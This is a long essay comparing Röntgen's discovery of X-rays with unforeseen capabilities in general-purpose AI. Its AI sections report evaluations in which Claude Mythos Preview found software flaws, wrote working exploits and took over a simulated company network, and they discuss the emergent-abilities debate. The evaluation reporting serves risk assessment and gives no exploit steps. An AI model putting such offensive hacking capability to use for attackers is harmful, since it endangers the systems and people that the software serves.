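# Röntgen's accidental discovery of X-rays as a precedent for unforeseen hazards in general-purpose AI

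## How Röntgen found X-rays, and what it means to use the discovery as a precedent

X-rays are a form of radiation that passes easily through flesh, wood and paper, while denser things such as bone and metal cast shadows. The German physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen discovered them at the University of Würzburg on 8 November 1895, while working with an electrical tube that physicists had built to study something else. Surgeons were using the rays within weeks. Reports of skin burns soon followed, and cancers appeared among X-ray workers within about a decade, before doctors could explain how the rays did the damage.

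A few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed this history because AI developers also find abilities in their systems that they did not set out to build, and some of those abilities could do harm. A precedent is a past case used as a reason to expect something, or to act in some way, in a similar present case. Whether X-rays are a fair precedent for AI depends on what happened in Würzburg and how much of it has a counterpart in AI.

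### The tube

A cathode-ray tube is a glass tube with most of the air pumped out and a metal electrode at each end. A high voltage drives a stream of electrons away from the negative electrode, the cathode. Physicists named the stream "cathode rays" before they knew what it was made of. The German glassblower Heinrich Geissler made the first such tubes, in 1857 according to EBSCO. William Crookes in England then used stronger pumps. *Radiation Evangelists* (2020), a history of early radiation therapy, describes how Crookes watched a dark space around the cathode spread as the pressure fell, until it filled the tube and the glass at the far end began to glow. So little gas remained that the electrons flew the whole length of the tube and hit the glass. Such tubes became known as Crookes tubes.

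The glow entertained the public, and physicists wanted to know what caused it. Philipp Lenard won a Nobel Prize for his work on cathode rays. In his prize lecture, *On cathode rays*, Lenard (1906) recalled that his superior, Heinrich Hertz, most wanted to know whether the rays were something happening in matter or in the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. So experimenters put metal crosses in the path of the rays to see the shadow on the glass, and used magnets to see the shadow move. They were studying the nature of electricity and matter, not medicine.

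The same tube produces X-rays without alteration. Electrons cross it at great speed and stop abruptly when they hit glass or metal, and part of their energy leaves as X-rays. The physicist George Barker gave an early version of this explanation in his 1899 preface to *Röntgen Rays*, a collection of memoirs by Röntgen, Stokes and Thomson. He wrote that fast, negatively charged cathode rays set off sudden pulses in the ether when a solid obstacle stops them. Physicists later dropped the ether from the explanation but kept the sudden stop. A tube driven hard enough was therefore giving off X-rays whether or not anybody in the room could detect them.

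### From Lenard's window to Röntgen's screen

The way to detect X-rays came from an experiment on cathode rays. Lenard first tried to pass cathode rays out of the tube into open air through a quartz plate 2.4 millimetres thick, but failed. Hertz then found that very thin metal leaf lets the rays through. Lenard replaced the quartz with a metal plate, made a small hole in it, sealed the hole with aluminium foil just strong enough to hold back the air, and scattered a few grains of phosphor on the foil. The grains glowed. When he moved a phosphorescent screen away from this window, the glow weakened, and at about eight centimetres the screen stayed dark because cathode rays do not travel far in ordinary air.

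There was one practical nuisance. The glass of the tube glowed too, and could outshine a faint screen, so Lenard covered the tube.

Röntgen copied the arrangement, including the cover. In an early 1896 interview for McClure's Magazine, he told H. J. W. Dam that he had long followed the work of Hertz and Lenard and had found time for his own experiments at the end of October. On 8 November he was passing current through a tube shielded with black cardboard. Nearby lay a sheet of paper coated with barium platinocyanide, which fluoresces (gives off visible light when radiation strikes it), and he noticed a dark line across it. The line was a shadow, which meant that the rest of the paper was glowing, even though the cardboard blocked every kind of light then known, including that of an electric arc. When Dam asked what he thought, Röntgen said that he "did not think" but "investigated."

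He moved the screen back. It still glowed at two metres, twenty-five times the distance at which Lenard's screen had gone dark.

Accounts differ over which type of tube Röntgen used. He told Dam it was a Crookes tube. *W. C. Roentgen and the Discovery of the Roentgen Rays* (Glasser, 1931) reports that he described a Hittorf tube in his public lecture the following January. Lenard wrote that Röntgen was the first to use a tube of Lenard's own improved design. The difference hardly matters for the physics, since Röntgen's paper lists all three as suitable.

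Röntgen spent the next seven weeks running tests, mostly alone. The day-to-day record is gone because he stipulated that his laboratory papers be burned at his death, according to *The first X-ray photograph* (Marsden, 2015). His results survive in *On a New Kind of Rays*, the paper he wrote that December. He reported that the screen lit up even behind a thousand-page book, two packs of cards or thick blocks of wood. Fifteen millimetres of aluminium weakened the effect greatly, and 1.5 millimetres of lead stopped it almost completely. When he held a hand before the screen, he saw the bones. Density clearly mattered most, but it did not explain everything. A sheet of aluminium had to be about 200 times as thick as a sheet of platinum to cast the same shadow, far more than the difference in density would suggest.

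He also replaced the screen with photographic plates, which gave him a record that did not depend on his eyesight. Prisms and lenses, which bend ordinary light, had no definite effect on the new rays.

Röntgen used a magnet to test whether the new rays were cathode rays. All known kinds of cathode rays bend in a magnetic field, but the new rays did not bend even in a very strong one. He then used the magnet to move the cathode rays inside the tube onto a different patch of glass, and found that the new rays now came from that patch. He concluded that the new rays were distinct from cathode rays, which produced them where they struck the glass. He called the new rays X-rays for brevity and suggested, wrongly, that they might be lengthwise vibrations of the ether.

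On 28 December 1895 Röntgen handed the paper to the president of the Würzburg Physical-Medical Society, which accepted it for publication without waiting for a lecture. He sent some of the pictures to friends, including Franz Exner, who showed them to guests in Vienna. One guest was the son of a newspaper publisher, and on 5 January 1896 the story was on the front page of *Die Presse*. About four weeks after the announcement, Dam reported that surgeons in Vienna were photographing embedded bullets instead of probing for them, and that a picture had revealed a small knife-blade in the spine of a paralysed sailor in London. Glasser collected more than a thousand scientific articles on X-rays from 1896 alone.

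### General-purpose models

The AI side of the comparison concerns general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and which can do many tasks, including ones the developers did not choose in advance. Today's chatbots and coding assistants run on them. In the first and broadest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous collection of text, computer code and often images. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its predictions. Developers do not specify which skills the model should learn in this stage. Skills build up as by-products of better prediction. Being able to program, for example, helps a model predict the next line of a program, and the same is true of translation, chemistry and chess commentary.

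In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on examples of the answers they want and on tasks where a person or a program can score the result. They deliberately develop some of the model's skills at this stage, but those skills may also serve purposes that nobody chose. A model that can find software flaws in order to repair them has much of the skill needed to find flaws in order to break in. Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by trying it out, and they can only try the tasks they think of. Röntgen's predecessors were in a similar position, because their tubes gave off X-rays but they had no fluorescent screen in the right place to reveal them.

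### Arguing from one case to another

That last sentence draws a likeness, which is only the first part of an argument from precedent. The full argument is that a past case had certain features and a certain outcome, a present case shares those features, and the two cases do not differ in any way that affects the outcome. Therefore we should expect the same outcome, or do now what it would have been wise to do then.

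Most of the difficulty in arguing from a precedent is showing that the differences between the cases don't matter. Shared features lend the argument little support if they didn't help cause the outcome, and a single difference can defeat it if the outcome depended on something the new case lacks. For example, Röntgen's first paper showed that a thin sheet of lead stops the rays from a tube like his, and later workers could use this fact to design protection. Someone who argues that people will learn to use AI safely because they learned to use X-rays safely has to explain what would serve the same purpose as lead.

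How closely the X-ray case must resemble AI also depends on what the argument is for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, argues that authors can draw cautionary lessons from nuclear history without a close match between the two technologies, but that copying a nuclear policy over to AI requires one. Likewise, using the X-ray precedent to recommend checking instruments for unintended effects requires much less similarity than using it to set an exposure limit for AI. The review also cites a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) about reasoning from a single case and from a historical record that may be biased. Röntgen's discovery is a single case, and people remember it because the unexpected effect turned out to be enormous, while instruments that only did what their makers intended have left no comparable stories.

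Four features carry the comparison between X-rays and AI:

- **The instrument had another purpose.** Röntgen was using the tube to study cathode rays.
- **The effect was unforeseen.** He expected a screen to glow only when he held it close to the tube.
- **The effect was both useful and harmful.** The rays that burned skin also shrank tumours. They made hair fall out, and by the account in *Radiation Evangelists* hair removal became one of their most lucrative early uses.
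- **People understood the harm later than the use.**

The early documents bear out the last of these. Röntgen recorded that an eye placed close to the apparatus sees nothing, and the only precaution in his paper is that experimenters should not leave photographic plates in their box near the tube. Dam put his eyes in the path of the rays and felt nothing. People's worries about X-rays in early 1896 were largely about modesty. A London newspaper complained of their "revolting indecency", and on 19 February a member of the New Jersey legislature introduced a bill to ban X-rays in opera glasses. When Röntgen lectured in January, the only doubter in the room was a surgeon, who questioned whether the method would be much use for diagnosing internal complaints.

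Few people have explicitly compared early X-rays with AI, and those who have mostly write for a general audience. The fullest comparison is a podcast episode released on the anniversary of the discovery, *AI and Radioactive Shoe Salesmen* (Strickland, 2023), which likens the rush to put AI into every business to the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to check the fit of customers' shoes. Strickland reasonably objects to using a powerful technology for a trivial purpose before understanding it, but his example isn't one of an unforeseen hazard, because the shops were ignoring a danger that others had already pointed out. By his own dates, the shoe machines reached the market in 1927, and Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally had died in 1904, after years of X-ray work that led to the loss of both his arms.

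Alun Morgan, who works for a supplier of electronics materials, draws a milder lesson in a trade-magazine column. He compares the early enthusiasm for X-rays with the medical use of AI systems whose reasoning even experts cannot follow, and asks whether the first X-ray workers could have understood the risk with almost no data. In *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, Dobrev (2018) asks whether anyone in 1896 could have foreseen the power of nuclear technology, and wants AI, like nuclear technology, kept out of the public's hands. The 1896 example is weak support for that proposal, because people who could not see what was coming would have had little basis for deciding which discoveries to restrict.

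Strickland also suggests a fifth feature, that the hazard stayed the same once people had found it. Public feeling about radiation swung from delight to dread after the atomic bombs of 1945, he says, but "the radiation itself never changed". This needs qualifying even for X-rays, because the machines changed quickly. Within weeks of the announcement, a London experimenter with stronger electrical equipment had cut the exposure for a photograph from fifteen minutes to four. But a given amount of radiation still acted on tissue in the same way, so a measurement made on one machine was useful for judging the next. A 1948 survey of forty-odd shoe-shop machines in Detroit found outputs of 16 to 75 roentgens a minute (the roentgen is a unit of X-ray exposure), which anyone could compare with a recommended limit of 0.1 roentgen a day. Measurements of an AI model carry over less easily. Its users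 can give it new tools, and anyone with a copy of its weights can train it further, so a test result holds for the weights, tools and prompts that the testers used.

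## The case for the precedent: instruments do things they were not built to do

Physicists had been running Crookes tubes for more than fifteen years before Röntgen saw his screen glow. If his tube gave off X-rays, many of theirs must have too. The best case for the precedent starts with a whole profession's failure to recognize what its equipment was doing, rather than with Röntgen's luck.

### Kuhn's argument about apparatus

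The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn examines why X-rays shocked physicists in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, the sixth chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Accepted theory did not rule X-rays out. Physicists already knew of visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation, and could have added X-rays to the list as calmly as chemists added new elements to the periodic table. Instead, Lord Kelvin at first called them an elaborate hoax.

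Kuhn argued that the rays violated an expectation built into laboratory practice. The decision to use a particular apparatus in a particular way, he wrote, "carries an assumption that only certain sorts of circumstances will arise." Physicists who set up a cathode-ray tube assumed that everything of interest happened inside the glass or, after Lenard's experiments, within a few centimetres of the tube's window. They did not need to state this assumption, but it showed in what they placed near the tube and where they looked.

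After Röntgen's announcement, no one who owned a cathode-ray tube could assume that it did only what it was built to do. Many European laboratories had such equipment by the 1890s, so Kuhn reasoned that other experimenters must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. The rays might have caused some of the effects they had explained in other ways. These experimenters would now have to shield familiar apparatus with lead and repeat finished work, because they had failed to control a relevant variable.

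Kuhn supported the point with other cases besides X-rays, which helps with the worry about arguing from a single case. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both examined oxygen with a standard test for the "goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and so did oxygen, so both men took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. In the 1930s, researchers who bombarded uranium with neutrons expected to make heavy elements, so they mostly tested for those. They studied the reaction for almost five years before they recognised that the uranium was splitting into much lighter elements.

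Kuhn chose these cases because each ended in a discovery, so we cannot use them to estimate how often an instrument has an important effect that its users miss. They do show that careful people miss such effects for ordinary reasons. A test can work well on the question it was designed for without revealing that another question needs asking. Kuhn still thought research would be inconceivable without standard tests and instruments.

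### People who had the rays and missed them

The near misses before 1895 support Kuhn. The best documented took place on 22 February 1890 at the University of Pennsylvania, where the physicist Arthur Goodspeed and the photographer William Jennings spent the evening photographing electric sparks. Afterwards, Goodspeed brought out some Crookes tubes to amuse Jennings while photographic plates still lay on the table. The next day Jennings wrote that one plate had come out spotted with two disks. Nobody could explain them, and the plate was set aside, according to an 1896 account in Scientific American that JF Ptak Science Books (2019) reprints.

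Six years later Goodspeed read about Röntgen, remembered the plate and repeated that evening's work with the same equipment. The disks appeared again, and they were the shadows of coins. He had had all the equipment he needed in 1890 but had not known there was anything to photograph. "We can claim no merit for the discovery," he told an audience, "for no discovery was made." By then he was already using the tubes, and Penn Today reports that he joined surgeons at the university almost immediately to take some of the first X-ray pictures of patients.

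In a 1929 letter to Röntgen's biographer Otto Glasser, Goodspeed regretted "our laxity in not following the matter up". Bosch (2015), in *Verpasste Lorbeeren oder der erste Strahlenunfall der Geschichte vor 125 Jahren* ("Missed laurels, or the first radiation accident in history 125 years ago"), quotes the letter and reports that Goodspeed had put the negative away with other odd plates. The lapse is easier to forgive because he had a collection of unexplained marks and no reason to think this one mattered more than the rest.

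Baigrie (2002), in *Röntgen's Mysterious X Rays*, writes that plates lying near Crookes's tubes also frequently fogged, and that he returned some to the manufacturer with a complaint about their condition. Kuhn had heard a more flattering version from the physicist George Thomson, in which the fogged plates put Crookes on the track of the discovery. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if Crookes returned the plates as defective, he had already settled on an explanation. Other scientists saw materials glow near their tubes but never traced the cause, including one who, Kuhn writes, was later chagrined to have missed the discovery.

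All these people had an easy explanation, usually a bad plate. Röntgen's cardboard cover and the distance of his screen ruled out the easy ones.

People can therefore be exposed to a hazard before anyone has identified it. The rays that left images of Goodspeed's coins on a photographic plate would also have reached the two men beside the table. Bosch calls the evening the first radiation accident in history, although the only damage he reports was to the plate.

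Röntgen nearly missed one effect of the rays on himself. His first paper called them invisible to the eye, but ORAU's *Wilhelm Röntgen and the Invisible Light* quotes a note from his record book, written at the beginning of November 1895, that describes a feeble sensation of light across his whole field of vision. He was standing in a dark room while a tube discharged behind a wooden door. He published the note only in his third paper on X-rays, after G. Brandes had shown that people can see sufficiently energetic X-rays as a blue-grey glow. Röntgen was considerably protected from the rays by luck, because he worked in a zinc cabinet with a lead plate on one side. Baigrie points out that he had installed this shielding to keep stray emanations out of his experiments.

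### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest recent counterpart in AI is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, describes a month of security tests on the model. When a user directed it to, the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to make a program do what it should not. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one the next morning.

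The researchers wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." This is a developer's account of its own intentions. Outsiders have reason to question how surprised the developer could have been, but the change from the previous model is easier to measure.

Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then asked its models to write exploits for the old version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Mythos Preview, describes a test of 250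 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes came from those trials, the success rate was about 72 per cent.

The 181 successful attempts came in a test that left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines the damage from a successful attack, along with other defences. Almost all of them used the same two flaws, so they were not 181 different ways in. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Across both versions of the test it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

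In another test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, across roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash the model could cause from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, caused a handful at levels 3 and 4, and took full control of ten separate, fully patched targets.

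Outside groups found a similar jump. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the whole sequence, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two new benchmarks from academic groups, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and the ExploitBench researchers verified the ExploitBench results.

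| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Targets fully controlled in the crash test | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitBench: flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym: successes with the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
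| Average steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AISI |

Röntgen was not looking for X-rays, and by Baigrie's account the screen that revealed them just happened to be lying on a nearby table. Anthropic, by contrast, was checking for security abilities with a set of tests that it had also run on earlier models. A month before the announcement, its researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

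Kuhn's point about instruments still applies to the tests, because people who choose a test also choose the range of results they are prepared to see. Anthropic ran 35 hacking puzzles from a public set called Cybench, and Mythos Preview solved all of them in every trial, so the puzzles could no longer measure the limit of its ability. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier public benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could demonstrate that a flaw existed, not whether it could do damage with one.

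### Why training for repair might also train for attack

Carlini and colleagues offer a brief mechanism. The improvements that make the model better at patching flaws, they write, also make it better at exploiting them. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of security requests that could serve either defence or attack, gives a helpful way to see why. It divides the work on a flaw into three stages:

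- **Analysis** identifies the kind of flaw, its cause and the part of the program it affects.
- **A proof of concept** sets the flaw off, often by crashing the program, and so shows that it is real.
- **An exploit** turns the flaw into something an attacker wants, such as unauthorised access.

A programmer repairing a security flaw needs an analysis of it and usually wants a proof of concept to check that the repair works. An attacker needs both too. Only the exploit is mainly useful to attackers, and writing one still takes a good deal of ordinary programming skill, such as reading unfamiliar code, predicting how it will handle strange input, and learning from experiments. Training that rewards a model for good repairs strengthens these skills by adjusting its weights, and the model uses the same weights when someone asks it to attack.

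Understanding code cannot fully explain the ability to exploit flaws, because Opus 4.6 was good at finding them but very bad at exploiting them. Part of the explanation may be that small chances of failure compound over many steps. Suppose an exploit takes twenty steps, all of which have to work, and success at one step does not affect the others. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the exploit about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). If the model improves to 98 per cent per step, it will complete the exploit about 67 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a steady gain in a shared skill could look like the sudden arrival of a new one. Anthropic's testers suspected something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, which seemed to recognise the two most promising Firefox flaws but could not turn them into anything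 usable.

Several measurements fit the idea of a shared skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of security tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering from data published by METR, a research non-profit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single general score predicts a model's results on most tests fairly well, though some models are stronger in one area than another.

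*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines the link more directly by testing whether records of a model doing one kind of work predict its ability at another. Records of coding work and of security work each predicted capability in the other, with squared errors of 0.35 and 0.33, against 2.14 and 1.39 for a baseline method. But the same records also predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as records from those subjects did, which suggests broad competence at least as much as a specific link between repair and attack. None of these measurements shows cause, because two skills will also rise together if developers train for both.

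A better test is to train a model for software repair and see how its security skills change. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) includes a similar comparison, and the result goes against the simple version of the mechanism. *Cyber-Zero* tested two models that other researchers had trained for software engineering on hacking puzzles. The smaller model solved none. The larger solved 12.7 per cent on average, while a general-purpose model of the same size solved 23.2 per cent. After further training on 9,464 worked examples of security tasks, the two software models rose to 16.7 and 26.3 per cent. The paper concludes that debugging skill does not transfer to security.

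That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The smaller model failed because it no longer followed instructions properly, which the paper attributes to severe overfitting, meaning that training had fitted it too closely to one kind of task. The general-purpose model in the comparison also differed slightly from the one that the software models had started from. The experiment does show that a model can gain skill in repair without gaining skill in attack. Anthropic credits broad gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and narrow training of a small model may work quite differently.

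The electrons in a cathode-ray tube produce X-rays whatever the experimenter wants. But the link between repair and attack in a model is a tendency that seems to depend on the model's size and how its developers train it.

The two cases are more alike in how the side effect arose. The stronger pumps that made the tube better for studying cathode rays also made it a better source of X-rays. If Anthropic's account is right, its programmers did much the same thing when they made a model better at coding and it could then attack software.

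### How well the cases match

Of the four features in the comparison, the mixture of use and harm matches best. The same X-ray beam could show a surgeon a bullet and burn the patient's skin, and a model that finds a software flaw gives the same information to someone who will repair it and someone who will exploit it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. In this case, the hazard nobody had identified was in the software, and the model's skill made it much easier for anyone to find. The maintainers have since repaired the flaw.

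The precedent fits less closely when it comes to intended use. Physicists studying cathode rays had no plans for a machine that could show the inside of the body. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to depart from, and its developers want it to find and fix software flaws, which is close to writing exploits.

The precedent fits even less well on surprise. Nobody in 1895 was tracking the progress of cathode-ray tubes towards X-rays, whereas Anthropic had tests in place, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of an existing trend. The size of the jump may have been hard to predict, but people expected progress in that direction.

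The last feature, that people understood the harm later than the use, does not apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic recognised the danger before general release and gave the model only to selected partners, whereas surgeons using X-rays in 1896 had no such warning.

The older pattern better fits the models that came before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI finds strong evidence of a leap in writing exploits but much weaker evidence of one in finding flaws, where earlier models were already very good. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models, whose weights anyone can download, recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one, so this does not show that the small models match Mythos Preview. But people who had downloaded them for other work already had part of that ability on their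 own computers, and many would have had no reason to test for it.

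## The objection that neither case was an accident

Calling a discovery an accident suggests that it might easily not have happened. That may be misleading for both X-rays and Claude Mythos Preview, because physicists had spent decades building more powerful cathode-ray tubes and Anthropic was deliberately making its models better programmers. If these results were foreseeable, they are poor examples of unforeseen hazards.

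### Were X-rays predictable?

The historian Jeffrey Womack writes in *Radiation Evangelists* that the discovery of X-rays, which people sometimes put down to luck, was "the predictable result of ongoing research" into cathode rays. Stronger electrical equipment and better tubes had made that research possible. Womack begins with Michael Faraday, who suggested in 1816 that matter had a fourth state beyond gas but had no way to test the idea. Geissler's tubes later provided a way. Crookes lectured on his own results in 1879, and other experimenters rushed to repeat them with similar tubes, which could also produce X-rays.

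The near misses before 1895 support Womack. So many people were running the tubes that somebody was likely to notice the rays before long, even if any one experimenter was unlikely to. Suppose 200 laboratories had the equipment, and each had a 1 per cent chance in any year of noticing something odd and following it up. The chance that at least one would do so within the year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

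Kuhn nevertheless calls X-rays "a classic case of discovery through accident" in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. He argues that nobody could have predicted them from the theories of the day. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism was not yet accepted everywhere, and the particle theory of cathode rays was only one of several speculations. A physicist would have needed something like both to work out that charged particles should give off radiation when they stop suddenly.

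Womack and Kuhn can both be right, because they are talking about different predictions. A physicist in 1890 could reasonably have predicted that somebody would soon find something strange with a Crookes tube, but that prediction would have given no one a reason to stand behind a sheet of lead. Physicists had no table of what the tube might do, whereas chemists knew where the gaps in the periodic table were. As Kuhn notes, filling one of those gaps therefore brought congratulations rather than surprise.

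It is also easy for a historian to call a discovery "predictable" after learning which line of research succeeded. To show that X-rays themselves were foreseeable, Womack would need to cite a physicist who described them before November 1895.

### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to attack software?

A blunter form of the objection in AI is that the developer may have trained the model to do exactly what it turned out to do. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview's security abilities, but some outsiders suspect that it did. They are speculating without inside information and contradicting the developer, but their reasoning is worth following.

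The suspected method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Attacking software suits this method because open-source programs provide a huge supply of practice targets, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had systems for training models on coding tasks and testing their security skills, so it could have turned the tests into training exercises with little extra work.

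Mythos Preview's results also give some reason to suspect that its developer added security practice to its training. The model improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering, and less at most other things. This is weak evidence, though, because small gains compound over the steps of an exploit, so an even improvement in underlying ability could produce the same uneven results.

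Anthropic's later reports give the suspicion some further support. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and said it was comparable at AI research to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every security test. If security skill simply followed from general skill, we might expect a smaller gap. But the models may differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that Anthropic trained the Mythos models on attacks.

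The developer's statement and the suspicion could also both be partly true, though only Anthropic can confirm this. "Did not explicitly train" could mean that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no more security practice than usual, while its usual training already included some tasks that resemble hacking.

If the suspicion is right, Mythos Preview is a bad example of an instrument doing something it was not built to do, because its developers chose to train it in the skill. The model could still have surprised them, since developers can train a model for a task without knowing how good the model will become.

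### How far ahead of the trend was it?

In June 2026, Epoch AI measured how large the surprise was. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single score for each model, and compared the scores with a straight-line trend that began in early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

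A model that kept to the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's April score in about November 2026, so the score came about seven months early. That makes the jump look much less mysterious than the raw counts do, since a rise from two working Firefox exploits to 181 looks like the arrival of a new ability.

The estimate depends on some judgements about the tests. Most of the lead came from four benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, because models had nearly reached the top of older ones. For ExploitGym, Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as a perfect score, since the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws could give an attacker full control. Any ceiling above 50 per cent gives much the same estimate. Epoch AI also explains that some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they had compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker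 checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved partway through its development.

Epoch AI drew its trend line after Mythos Preview came out, so the seven months do not measure the error of a published forecast. AISI's estimates are closer to a real test because it made them beforehand. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months.

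Doubling every 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. Three months of new evidence had therefore roughly doubled the growth that a forecaster would expect over the next year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI cannot say precisely by how much. The longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A later checkpoint of the same model took over the 32-step simulated network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the checkpoint AISI tested first. It also finished a second network, which all other models had failed to finish. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, and that its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

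### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Well before Mythos Preview, researchers were arguing about whether anyone could predict such jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. As models grow, performance stays close to random guessing and then rises sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

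Their most instructive example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters, its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged the remedy even though they knew about the failure.

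In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sharp rises came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Errors compound over the parts of an answer as they do over the steps of an exploit. If a model gets each of L parts right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L, while the average number of wrong parts is only L(1 − p). For an answer with ten parts:

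| Chance of getting each part right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When a model's accuracy on each part rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 11 per cent to 60 per cent. Scoring only whole answers therefore makes an ability seem to appear, even though the number of mistakes declines steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a real answer are not independent, but their results had roughly the shape the formula predicts.

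They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, which can make it look completely incapable. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

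Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that on six tasks the probability the models assigned to the right answers rose before their scores did. They doubted that scoring could explain all the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice questions, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

The word "mirage" is unfortunate when the concern is harm. An attacker whose exploit fails at the ninth of ten steps does not get into the computer, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. The jump in successful attacks is real even if performance on the separate steps improves gradually, but measuring those steps gives people a chance to see the jump coming.

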